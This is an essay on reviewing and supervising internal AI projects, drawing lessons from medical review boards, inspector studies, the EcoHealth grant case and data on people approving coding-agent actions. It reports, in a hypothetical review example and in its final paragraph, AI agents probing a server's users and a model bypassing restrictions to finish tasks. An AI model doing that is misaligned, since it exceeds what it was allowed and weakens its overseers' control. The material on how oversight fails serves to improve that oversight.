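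Boards also have reasons to keep some kind of yearly check. The inspectors in 1998 wanted repeat review to find risks that emerged after approval, studies that had strayed beyond their limits, and results so good that the study ought to end. A board could not have known about any of these when it first judged a study low-risk. Pittsburgh may keep a study under yearly review if its researchers have broken the rules before, if it has distant sites, or if new findings call for more oversight. In the first two cases, a board has less reason to rely on researchers to report their own problems. Ohio State's staff said the vast majority of universities in the Big Ten, a group of large American universities, had kept some kind of annual check although the rule no longer required it.

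The exemption suits AI projects less well than medical ones. A survey that is harmless in its first year will usually be harmless in its third if nobody changes the questions, but an AI project can become riskier when the team swaps in a stronger model, even if the project's plan stays the same. An AI company could reasonably drop full review for projects that use a fixed model and have no access to outside systems, and ask their owners for a nine-minute status report instead.

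### Events that bring a review forward

A yearly review is of little use if a project changes completely in its second month. Companies therefore also need triggers, events that force a review before its scheduled date. HHS suggests that a board overseeing a high-risk trial might require a review after six months or once five people have enrolled, whichever comes first. An AI company could similarly require a review after a set number of hours of agent activity or a set amount of computing.

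The clearest trigger for a review is a new model, because much of what the committee concluded about the old one may no longer hold. Giving the project more autonomy or access is another trigger, including new tools, network connections or credentials, or permission to run for longer without a person checking. A change of owner should also trigger a review, though it can be short. The committee could ask the new owner to explain each condition of approval and the reason for it, and would soon learn whether the reasons had been lost.

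Small amendments are harder to deal with because no single one seems to justify a review. Together they open a gap, called scope drift, between what a committee approved and what a team is doing. In one extreme case, researchers implanted a medical device in three times the approved number of people. Inspectors discovered this while examining trials of four experimental devices, and all four trials had failings in repeat review. A trigger based on patient count would have required a review before the team exceeded the limit, whereas a yearly review could have come after the team had reached twice the limit.

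Drift can also happen with the committee's approval. Suppose each amendment to an AI project lets it run 10% more agents. Reviewers who compare each request with the previous version will never see a large change, but after 12 amendments the project will be running more than three times as many agents as at the start. HHS partly guards against this by not counting the review of an amendment as a review of the whole study, so the expiry date doesn't change. A company could also compare each request with the project as it stood at the last full review, and require another full review once the total increase passes 50%, which in this example would happen at the fifth amendment.

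Software should detect as many of these events as possible. A job scheduler can detect a new model, and a personnel system can flag an owner's departure. Drift begins with changes that project leaders think are too small to mention, so the company will miss those changes if it relies on project leaders to report them.

Too many triggers would overwhelm the committee. If each of the lab's 150 projects set off two triggers a year, the committee would have 300 reviews to do on top of the 240 already scheduled. Most triggered reviews should therefore cover only what has changed, without changing the date of the next full review.

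### How quickly an approval goes out of date

AI models are improving fast enough that a year is a long time for an approval to last. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measure progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. A year contains 12/3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, and:

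2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Suppose a committee approves a project for "coding agents" when the best agents have a time horizon of three hours. A year later, the same approval could cover agents with a time horizon of 30 hours. Work that a person once checked several times a day might now run unchecked for most of a working week. At that rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 3.2 between half-yearly reviews and about 1.8 between quarterly reviews.

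The growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would mean that horizons grow roughly eight- to 13-fold in a year. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

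A model with ten times the time horizon isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous. Newer models also don't change a project that keeps its old one, so a yearly review may be enough for that project. The figures are a better argument for naming the model in each approval, so that switching to a new one triggers a review, than for reviewing every project every three months.

### Timetables already in law

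California and New York both require quarterly summaries on internal use, but allow exceptions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. A developer can therefore choose a longer interval without asking for the state's agreement, as long as it is reasonable.

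New York's RAISE Act is stricter about this. Developers must report every three months unless the state's Department of Financial Services agrees to another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The current version of the act, which is closer to California's law than the original was, became law in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a developer counts as large if it had at least $500 million in revenue the previous year. In November 2026, the department opened registration for large developers and the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois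 has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In both California and New York, the summaries describe whatever assessments the developer has made, so reporting every three months does not guarantee a new assessment every three months. The summaries are also confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies are keeping to the schedule. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies publish redacted versions. As an example of how outsiders might check what companies report, it cites an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

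EU rules are less clear. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable general-purpose models, but does not say explicitly whether this covers internal use. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which binds only those that sign it. Delaney and colleagues argue that the Code covers internal use because it defines "use" to include use by the developer. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop or oversee other models, and justify accepting its remaining risks. As published in July 2025, the Code also requires signatories to update their reports at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, and sooner if something materially undermines the justification. The six-month schedule does not apply to models that a company never puts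 on the market.

These are all schedules for reports, and none makes a project's permission expire. If a company sends its quarterly summary late, it may face a penalty, but its internal projects can continue. A company that wants projects to stop unless somebody renews them has to write that rule itself.

### A proposed common standard for reports

Delaney and colleagues have proposed a single reporting standard that would satisfy California, New York and the EU, combining a regular schedule with triggers. A developer would first ask whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released to the public. The system could be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes dangerous goals harder to rule out. Adding one tool or fixing a bug would not normally count as making a system riskier.

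If the system is riskier, the developer would check whether its existing safety case still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The developer would have to send the regulator an update within 14 days if the risk from the model's means, motive or opportunity had increased, or after a serious and unforeseen incident. The update would cover the whole argument if the change had largely invalidated it, and only the affected part otherwise. If nothing had invalidated the safety case, the developer would still have to report every three months, but could largely repeat its last report.

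The quarterly report is meant to catch scope drift, in which small changes add up. The design is sensible, but it covers only a company's riskiest systems. Most of the invented lab's 150 projects would never appear in a report unless they used one of those systems, so the lab would still need its own review dates for the rest. The regulator might also receive a report up to two weeks after staff had started using a riskier model.

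A regular schedule alone would miss even more. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Six weeks is less than half of a quarter, so a model used internally for that long would more often than not reach the public before a quarterly report fell due. The 14-day rule could close most of that gap, provided someone at the company recognises that the old safety case no longer applies.

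## Making repeat reviews find problems

A scheduled review brings a project before the committee, but the committee still has to notice what is wrong with it. The HHS Office of Inspector General's 1998 study of repeat review, officially called continuing review, shows in unusual detail how hard this is.

### How medical boards reviewed running studies

The inspectors interviewed representatives of about 75 IRBs, attended board meetings and visited six boards at academic health centres. They didn't audit the boards or investigate particular studies, so their findings are good evidence of how boards worked but weak evidence of how many dangerous studies got past them. The inspectors said they weren't claiming that abuses were widespread. The six centres were among the most heavily funded in the country, so their boards were probably busier than most.

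A typical meeting at these centres lasted about two and a half hours. The average agenda had 18 initial reviews of new studies, nine expedited reviews (a simplified procedure for low-risk research), 43 amendments and 21 reports of adverse events, meaning serious and unexpected harm to a subject. That is 91 items in 150 minutes, or about 99 seconds each. Many amendments were trivial, and members had read some of the papers beforehand. But even if a board had spent the whole meeting on the 18 new studies, each would have had little more than eight minutes.

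Boards also had to fit in annual reviews of running studies, which those averages don't include. At one meeting the inspectors attended, the board approved several of these in the last 15 minutes, relying on what one member and the staff had already read. The inspectors called this "not at all uncommon". Some members thought annual reviews were the staff's job and barely looked at the reports before the meeting. Many considered the reviews unproductive unless a study was already known to have significant problems, even though the reviews are supposed to find such problems.

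Boards had far more adverse-event reports than they could use. One received about 200 a month, because companies running large trials would rather report too much than risk being sued. The reports seldom gave the number of patients in the trial, so a board couldn't tell whether three heart attacks had occurred among 30 people or 3,000. One official found that members had reviewed 53 reports over two meetings and that none had led to any change. Perhaps none should have, but the board had little means of knowing. An AI company's review committee would have the same difficulty with a list of 40 security alerts if nobody told it how many runs had produced them.

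The inspectors blamed workload first. Initial reviews at the six centres had risen by an average of 42% in five years, while hospitals pressed the doctors who volunteered for IRBs to spend their time on paying patients. IRBs also lacked specialists and had few members from outside the institution. In many large trials, a separate safety board analysed the data as the trial went on but rarely told the IRB what it had found. Some IRBs learned from the press that the FDA had taken action against one of their researchers.

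Trust between colleagues was another cause. "We are not watchdogs," one member told the inspectors, who agreed that this trust was valuable and that policing could damage it. They thought checking research properly without losing that trust might be the hardest task boards faced.

Later evidence doesn't settle whether boards have improved since the hurried repeat reviews described in 1998. In GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), 11 organisations that run boards reported using recommended practices to strengthen their reviews, such as auditing their own procedures. These were self-reports, and GAO chose the organisations for variety and warns against generalising from them. The federal agencies responsible for IRBs had never assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people, partly because no validated measure exists.

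### Finding enough time

The invented lab's committee would be just as hurried if it met for 150 minutes a month. Each of its 240 reviews a year would get seven and a half minutes. If staff checked the low-risk projects, the committee would have 150 reviews left, with 12 minutes for each.

Even that assumes the committee does nothing else. If it also considered six new proposals a month for ten minutes each, it would have 90 minutes left for repeat reviews, or about seven minutes per review. The new proposals would have used up all the time the staff checks had saved. A company should set aside separate time for repeat reviews, because a team waiting to start work will push harder for a place on the agenda than one already working.

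If the lab spent 30 minutes on each of the 60 high-risk reviews and 15 minutes on each of the 90 middle-risk ones, the reviews would take 52.5 hours a year. Monthly meetings provide only 30 hours, so the committee would have to meet twice a month, and somebody else would have to handle most of the new proposals. The 24 meetings would take the seven members a combined 420 hours a year, about a quarter of one full-time job. This is a modest expense for a company with 150 projects, although the best reviewers are often the people whose research time is most valuable.

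Most of the examination has to happen before the meeting. If one member spends two hours preparing each of the 150 reviews, that takes 300 hours a year, or 30 for each of ten members. Medical boards already gave each study to a primary reviewer, and GAO found in 1996 that the board might then spend only one or two minutes on it when it met. With so little discussion, the catch rate depends almost entirely on the primary reviewer, so it matters a great deal who that person is and what they examine.

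### Searching for something that is rarely there

If one in 20 of the lab's 150 reviews a year concerned a project with a serious problem, that would be seven or eight reviews. A member who led 15 reviews would come across fewer than one such project on average.

Psychologists have studied how this affects people by asking them to search hundreds of images for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in a bag. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

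Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in specialists doing their ordinary jobs. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of the images the radiologists saw showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a laboratory session, knowing they were in a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

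The comparison has an unavoidable weakness, because the laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the number of cancers. The researchers argue that radiologists should have tried harder in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have made the difference smaller. But this argument doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake, since a false alarm in the laboratory didn't send a healthy woman for more tests. The radiologists did raise slightly fewer false alarms in the clinic, although this could have been chance. Some of the missed cancers may therefore have been ones that a radiologist suspected but decided not to report.

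A committee could easily behave in the same way. A member who has never seen a review end a project may notice something odd and not mention it, because raising it would take ten minutes and is unlikely to change anything. The effect probably runs in the same direction for committees, but the percentages don't carry over, since reading a file and questioning its owner is very different from looking at an image.

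The rarest targets are the hardest to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a computer game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who looks for "problems" in general is looking for dozens of different things, each very rare. It may help to name two or three for each review, such as an agent using a credential that nobody gave it, and to change the list every time. However, reviewers may then pay less attention to anything that isn't on the list.

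### What helps people find rare problems

Urging people to be careful is unlikely to be enough. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of images in which targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly, though this also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes a similar remedy that mixes in known targets and gives feedback. The benefit depended on how often the same kind of target appeared among the known ones, so practice with one kind of problem may do little for another.

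Every few months, a committee could practise on two or three old cases, some with a known problem, and discuss what each member had missed. This would take perhaps an hour. The false alarms would be a bigger burden, because each one takes up a research team's time and reduces its goodwill.

Changing the question reviewers are asked is easier. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with about 40 adults each, in which people had to pick out whatever looked most like a target, even if none was there, instead of saying whether one was present. This greatly reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, without any training. Similarly, a committee chair could ask each member for the best reason to stop the project instead of asking "Any concerns?", which is easiest to answer with silence. Members would then have to look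 for a reason, even if they decided it wasn't good enough. Nobody seems to have tested this on committees, but trying it would take almost no effort.

Boredom may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when targets were rare, but in most of the analyses, mind wandering alone explained the misses about as well as mind wandering and rarity together. Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect, and searching for letters is duller than reviewing research. But reviewing 20 similar files in an afternoon could still be dull enough to make a reviewer's mind wander, and a break halfway through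 is an easy precaution.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers work separately. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test images didn't improve detection over having two people screen each image. If two reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a problem, at least one would notice it 75% of the time. With quarterly reviews, that would cut the average time a problem goes unnoticed from four and a half months to two and a half. But reviewers who read the same summary will tend to miss the same things, so the real gain would be smaller. They should write down their findings before they talk to each other. For the lab's 60 high-risk reviews, a second reviewer would take another 120 hours a year.

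### Putting repeat reviews first

The medical boards that left annual reviews to the last few minutes of meetings may have chosen the worst time for them. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed 12,017 food safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in New Jersey and Illinois. They compared each inspector's findings at the same establishment on different occasions.

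Inspectors reported 3.15% fewer violations for each inspection they had already done that day, or about 12% fewer at the fifth inspection than at the first. They also reported about 5% fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time, although this result was no longer statistically significant when the analysis controlled for the exact hour. Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors were saving cleaner establishments for later in the day and found no sign of it. They assume that inspectors don't invent violations, so they take a lower count to mean the inspector missed or ignored some.

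These effects are fairly small, and inspectors driving between restaurants tire differently from people sitting in a meeting. But putting the riskiest repeat reviews at the top of the agenda takes little effort. New proposals then have to wait, and their teams will complain. The committee also needs a rule that items it doesn't reach move to the next meeting, and it should schedule each review at least a month before the project expires so that one postponement doesn't stop the work.

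Inspectors' reports were also affected by what they had found at the previous establishment. Each violation there raised the number they reported at the next by about 1.5%. They reported 8% more after visiting a place that had become markedly worse, but visiting one that had improved made no clear difference. In the published version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the influence of the previous inspection doubled and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared.

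A chair could use this by starting with a project that has a known problem, or with a short account of something the committee missed. The risk is that whoever is reviewed next is treated unfairly. A restaurant inspector needs evidence of a specific violation, but a committee in a suspicious mood can delay a sound project on little more than a feeling. Requiring a written reason for any new condition would limit that risk.

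### Changing the reviewer

Inspectors seem to find fewer problems when they return to the same place, even though knowing it well should help them spot changes. Ibanez and Toffel found that restaurant inspectors reported 11% fewer violations at places they had inspected before. Jin and Lee found a similar pattern in Florida, where inspectors new to a restaurant reported 13–18% more violations than inspectors making a second visit. They think inspectors pay more attention the first time. They also found that restaurants adapt to what a particular inspector cares about. Project leaders might do the same without meaning any harm. After two reviews, they might know that one reviewer always asks about internet access and never about data, and prepare accordingly.

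*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) matched seven years of inspections at medical device plants with later product recalls. Compared with after an investigator's first visit to a plant, the recall hazard (the chance of a recall at any given time) was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. Inspection results were generally a good guide to later recalls but became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning.

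The pattern also appeared when the researchers looked only at routine inspections, and a plant's earlier inspection results didn't predict repeat visits by the same person. Both findings count against the explanation that managers send the same investigator back to plants already in trouble. A recall can also be a good sign, since an investigator who knows a plant well might persuade it to withdraw a faulty product, but that wouldn't easily explain why a clean inspection became less informative. The figure for third visits is less certain than the one for second visits, because the data contained 1,285 second visits and only 171 third ones.

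When reviewers rotate, a new reviewer has to learn the project and may not know why the committee attached a particular condition. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* reports that in 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also carried out the plant's previous inspection. The recall hazard rose with these consecutive visits, but fell with repeat visits where somebody else had inspected the plant in between. This suggests that two reviewers could take turns leading a project's review, with the other available to explain its history.

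This would require each of ten members to know 12 of the lab's 60 high- and middle-risk projects instead of six. A third person should replace one of the pair every year or two, since both will eventually get used to the project. The company should keep its experienced reviewers and move them between projects. Among the restaurant inspectors, those who had done more inspections overall reported slightly more violations.

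Some AI projects are so specialised that only two or three people outside the team can understand them, and those people may be close colleagues of the team's leader. A reviewer from another field can still check whether the team is doing the work that was approved. Judging whether the results are alarming may require an outside specialist, who will need access to confidential work.

### Looking at the work itself

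The lead reviewer needs more evidence than the owner's summary. In 1998 the HHS inspectors found that boards rarely visited research sites, although they had the power to observe research or send someone else to do so. When they did visit, it was usually because they had already heard of a problem. Independent boards were often far from the research, yet five of the 11 that the inspectors interviewed had no routine policy on site visits. These boards have since become more important. According to GAO, they reviewed 48% of research on certain investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012.

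Other people were already collecting much of the information the IRBs lacked. The National Cancer Institute, for example, required an audit of each site in its large cooperative trials at least every three years, but the auditors reported to the trial's sponsors and researchers, not to IRBs. One IRB had started asking sponsors for the data their safety boards used, and no sponsor had refused, but the inspectors knew of no other IRB that had asked.

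An AI review committee should also ask for records from outside the project team. Security staff have alerts, the job scheduler records every run, and other teams may have tested the same model. The lead reviewer can compare the models, tools and network connections in these records with those approved, often in less time than it takes to read a long summary.

The reviewer should also choose some runs at random and read what the agents did. If a tenth of a project's runs break one of the committee's conditions, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one. If only one run in 100 does, the chance falls to 18%. A small sample can therefore show how a project normally behaves, but it is likely to miss rare incidents, and finding those requires software that checks every run. At five minutes a run, reading 20 runs takes an hour and 40 minutes, which is nearly all of the reviewer's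 two hours. The committee might reserve samples of this size for high-risk projects and add an hour to the preparation time, which would take another 60 hours a year.

If the project leader picks the runs, the review is mostly a demonstration. The reviewer should instead sample runs from the scheduler's records, and needs enough access to open the logs without help.

### Giving someone the job of objecting

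Committee members who trust a project's leader may find it awkward to question the project. The committee can make this easier by assigning one person at each review to argue for stopping it. Everyone then knows the objections come with the role, so that person can be blunt without seeming to accuse a colleague.

The inspector and visual-search studies don't test this arrangement, and it could easily become a ritual. An objector who doesn't believe the argument may make it badly, and the others may then feel they have dealt with it. The role should therefore rotate, and the objector should see the first-hand evidence before the meeting and bring one specific finding from it. The objector should also be free to say that the strongest argument for stopping is weak. Preparation takes about an hour for each review, so the lab might do this only for high-risk projects.

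### A 30-minute review of a two-year-old project

| Minutes | Question | Evidence to have ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | What did the committee approve? | The original approval, the reason for each condition, and the total effect of all amendments |
| 5–13 | What is running now? | Models, tools, access and number of agents, taken from logs, with the lead reviewer's notes on a random sample of runs |
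| 13–20 | What would justify stopping? | The objector's best argument, and alerts as a share of runs |
| 20–25 | Who outside the team has looked? | Names, dates, what they could see and what they found |
| 25–30 | Should it continue? | A draft decision with a new expiry date |

In an invented example, a project trains agents to repair faulty software. Two years ago, the committee approved one model and up to 50 agents at a time, with no connection to other systems. The lead reviewer reads these terms aloud because the project's leader is likely to describe the current project instead. The leader can then correct any mistakes.

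According to the logs, the project is now on its third model and runs 160 agents. Last spring, an engineer also connected it to the server that supplies software packages because repairs kept failing without access. Each change had a sensible reason, but nobody has considered whether 160 agents running a much stronger model should be able to reach a server that the rest of the company depends on.

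When the chair asks what would justify stopping, the leader says the team would stop if anything serious happened. The committee should ask the leader to name an observable event, such as an agent creating an account on the server. The objector reports that in two of the 20 sampled runs, an agent tried to list the server's users. This may have been harmless, but the team hadn't noticed it.

The leader then says that the security team has examined the project. That was 19 months ago, when the project used its first model and had no connection to the server, so nobody outside the project has looked at what is running now. The committee renews permission for three months instead of a year, removes the connection until security staff have examined it, and records the reason for this condition.

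The committee could not have got this far in seven and a half minutes. It also relied on two or three hours of preparation by the lead reviewer and an hour by the objector. If nobody has done this preparation, the committee should postpone the review, because another half-hour discussing the owner's summary would add very little.

### When every project passes

Suppose the lab's committee completes 150 reviews in a year and lets every project continue. If critics call this rubber-stamping, the committee's members can reasonably reply that teams know what the committee expects and don't submit bad projects, or that teams fix problems before the review. Medical boards spent considerable time sending flawed applications back for correction, and an approval rate that counts only final decisions doesn't show this work.

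The approval rate can't show who is right. If 1% of reviews concern a project that ought to stop, and the committee recognises half of those, each review has a 0.5% chance of ending in a refusal. The chance of a year without any refusals is then:

(1 − 0.005)^150 ≈ 47%

If 5% of a second committee's reviews concern a project that ought to stop, and it recognises only a tenth of those, each review still has a 0.5% chance of ending in a refusal, and the chance of a year without one is still 47%. But the second committee has missed almost seven bad projects on average, while the first has missed fewer than one.

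Other records can help tell them apart. A committee that examines projects properly will sometimes shorten a permission, add a condition or find a difference between the logs and the owner's account. If a committee has done none of these in 150 reviews, it is much harder to believe that all the projects were good. But a company shouldn't set a target for such findings, because reviewers could meet it by adding pointless conditions.

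It can also use a test from Ball and colleagues, which checks whether projects that passed without comment later have fewer incidents than projects that drew concerns. With 150 projects and few incidents, this may take several years to show anything. Planting flawed submissions would give an answer sooner.

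## Supervising work that is far away or runs unattended

When contractors, a partner laboratory or an overseas office do the work, they may keep the logs themselves and have their own reasons for not sharing them with reviewers. When AI agents run overnight, the company owns every log, but there may be far too much to read, and an agent can do damage before anyone looks.

### The late report on EcoHealth's virus research

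EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit research organisation in New York, held three NIH grants worth about $8.0 million and passed $1.8 million to eight other organisations, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which did experiments on coronaviruses. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) examines how NIH supervised EcoHealth and how EcoHealth supervised its partners.

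NIH had been concerned about the Wuhan work since at least 2016, when it asked whether the experiments fell under a government pause on funding research that might make certain viruses more dangerous. It decided they didn't, but attached a condition. By the grant's fifth year (June 2018 to May 2019), EcoHealth had to tell NIH immediately if an experiment produced a virus that grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain.

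EcoHealth's report on that year was due by the end of September 2019. Under HHS policy, NIH staff had 30 days after that to follow up on a missing report. They first asked for it in July 2021, almost 22 months after the due date, and EcoHealth filed it 11 days later. After reading it, NIH concluded that one experiment had exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately.

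EcoHealth disputes this. It says it tried to file the report in July 2019, but NIH had just renewed the grant for five years and the online system locked it out. The inspectors found a draft from that month and a message to NIH about the report, but no mention of a technical problem. EcoHealth also says it had already described the same experiment in its report on the fourth year, but NIH couldn't determine whether it had. The inspectors didn't judge the science. NIH told them it did not believe either experiment was connected with the virus that caused COVID-19.

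The laboratory's notebooks might have settled the argument. NIH asked for them in November 2021 and EcoHealth passed on the request, but the inspectors saw no evidence that EcoHealth ever received them. EcoHealth's contracts gave it the right to examine the laboratory's records. However, NIH had ordered EcoHealth to stop paying the laboratory 18 months before the request, so the laboratory no longer had much reason to cooperate.

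### Relying on the next link's paperwork

NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan laboratory. Federal rules left EcoHealth to supervise the laboratory, and NIH supervised the work mainly by reading EcoHealth's reports and corresponding with its staff. EcoHealth's staff met the laboratory's scientists at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019 and travelled to Wuhan at least once a year. But NIH depended on EcoHealth to write down what it learned, and when a report did not arrive, nobody at NIH followed up.

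NIH was paying attention to the grant while the report was missing. It cancelled the grant in April 2020, reinstated and suspended it in July, and wrote to EcoHealth several times over the following year, but the inspectors found no sign that it mentioned the missing report during that time. Checking a list of overdue reports once a month would have been enough to catch the problem. NIH also failed to notice for more than five years that EcoHealth was not entering its payments to partners in a federal database, although the law required it.

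The inspectors chose EcoHealth because of existing concerns, so its record may be worse than most. But the problem went beyond one grantee. In a separate audit, *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required Audit Reports*, the same office found that NIH had not received most of the audit reports due from foreign grant recipients.

Long chains lose information even if every link is fairly reliable. Suppose a problem has to pass through three organisations before an AI company's overseers hear of it, and each passes on 80% of the problems it learns about. The overseers will hear of:

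0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

Improving one link to 95% would raise this to 61%. Adding a direct check that doesn't depend on the chain would instead raise it to 66%, even if the check finds only 30% of problems. But the check has to use different evidence. If the overseers read the same reports as everyone else, they will miss the same problems.

### What NIH changed

NIH required EcoHealth to inspect its partners' sites every six months and to report on its progress twice a year. In January 2025, HHS barred EcoHealth and its former president from federal funding for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025).

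NIH also changed its rules for other foreign partners. It first proposed that they hand over their laboratory notebooks and data at least every three months, according to WashU's *New NIH Data Requirement for Foreign Subrecipients* (2023). After researchers commented on the plan, NIH (2023) required access only once a year and allowed it to be entirely electronic. Even yearly access would have given EcoHealth copies of the disputed records while the laboratory was still cooperating.

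In May 2025, NIH announced that it would stop funding foreign partners through another organisation's grant (NIH, 2025). It introduced separate, linked awards for them, starting with applications due from 25 January 2026 (NIH, 2025). NIH can therefore track their funding directly. But the main institution still reports on everyone's scientific progress, so NIH could still learn of a worrying experiment through that institution, as before.

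Defining "immediate" notice was one of the simplest repairs, but it has taken the longest. The inspectors had found that NIH never made clear how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should give such notice, and NIH agreed to define the term within 90 days of their report. The HHS Office of Inspector General still listed that recommendation as open in July 2026.

An AI company can avoid some of these difficulties by having contractors work on its own computers, so it holds the logs from the start. This won't work for a partner that runs models on its own machines, and a partner with confidential work may refuse.

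### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Having an agent ask before it acts is an obvious way to supervise it, but people can stop paying close attention to the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue." By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

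A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the requests were probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

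Engineers would probably be more careful with their own code than testers were in an artificial environment. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the decline. But even if engineers were three times as likely to refuse dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half of them.

Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands and is now the default for many users. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the check alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

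Users were far more critical when Claude Code showed them a plan, rejecting 39% of plans. Many of those rejections must have been about taste or technical approach rather than danger. Still, people seem to think harder about one substantial question than about a long series of small ones. An overseer may do better to approve the plan for an overnight run, including what the agent may access, than to approve 200 separate commands.

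### Stepping in when needed

Experienced users might reasonably stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some support for this. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the work between a user's instructions), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

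The news site The Decoder, however, concluded in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. These users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. As Anthropic acknowledges, they may also have interrupted more because they were attempting harder tasks.

The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. The most common reason, given for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People were mostly helping it finish the job, which doesn't show that they would have noticed it doing something dangerous.

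These users were also at their desks, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the figures are weak evidence about overnight runs. Among agents that customers built on Anthropic's programming interface, humans had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the software that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. So people seem to supervise agents less closely on tasks where mistakes are harder to spot.

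Anthropic advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action and suggests asking instead whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The experiment with the testers supports the advice against requiring approval for every action. Making sure people can monitor and intervene is harder, since someone has to be available and know when to step in.

### OpenAI's long-running model

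OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it sometimes bypassed restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

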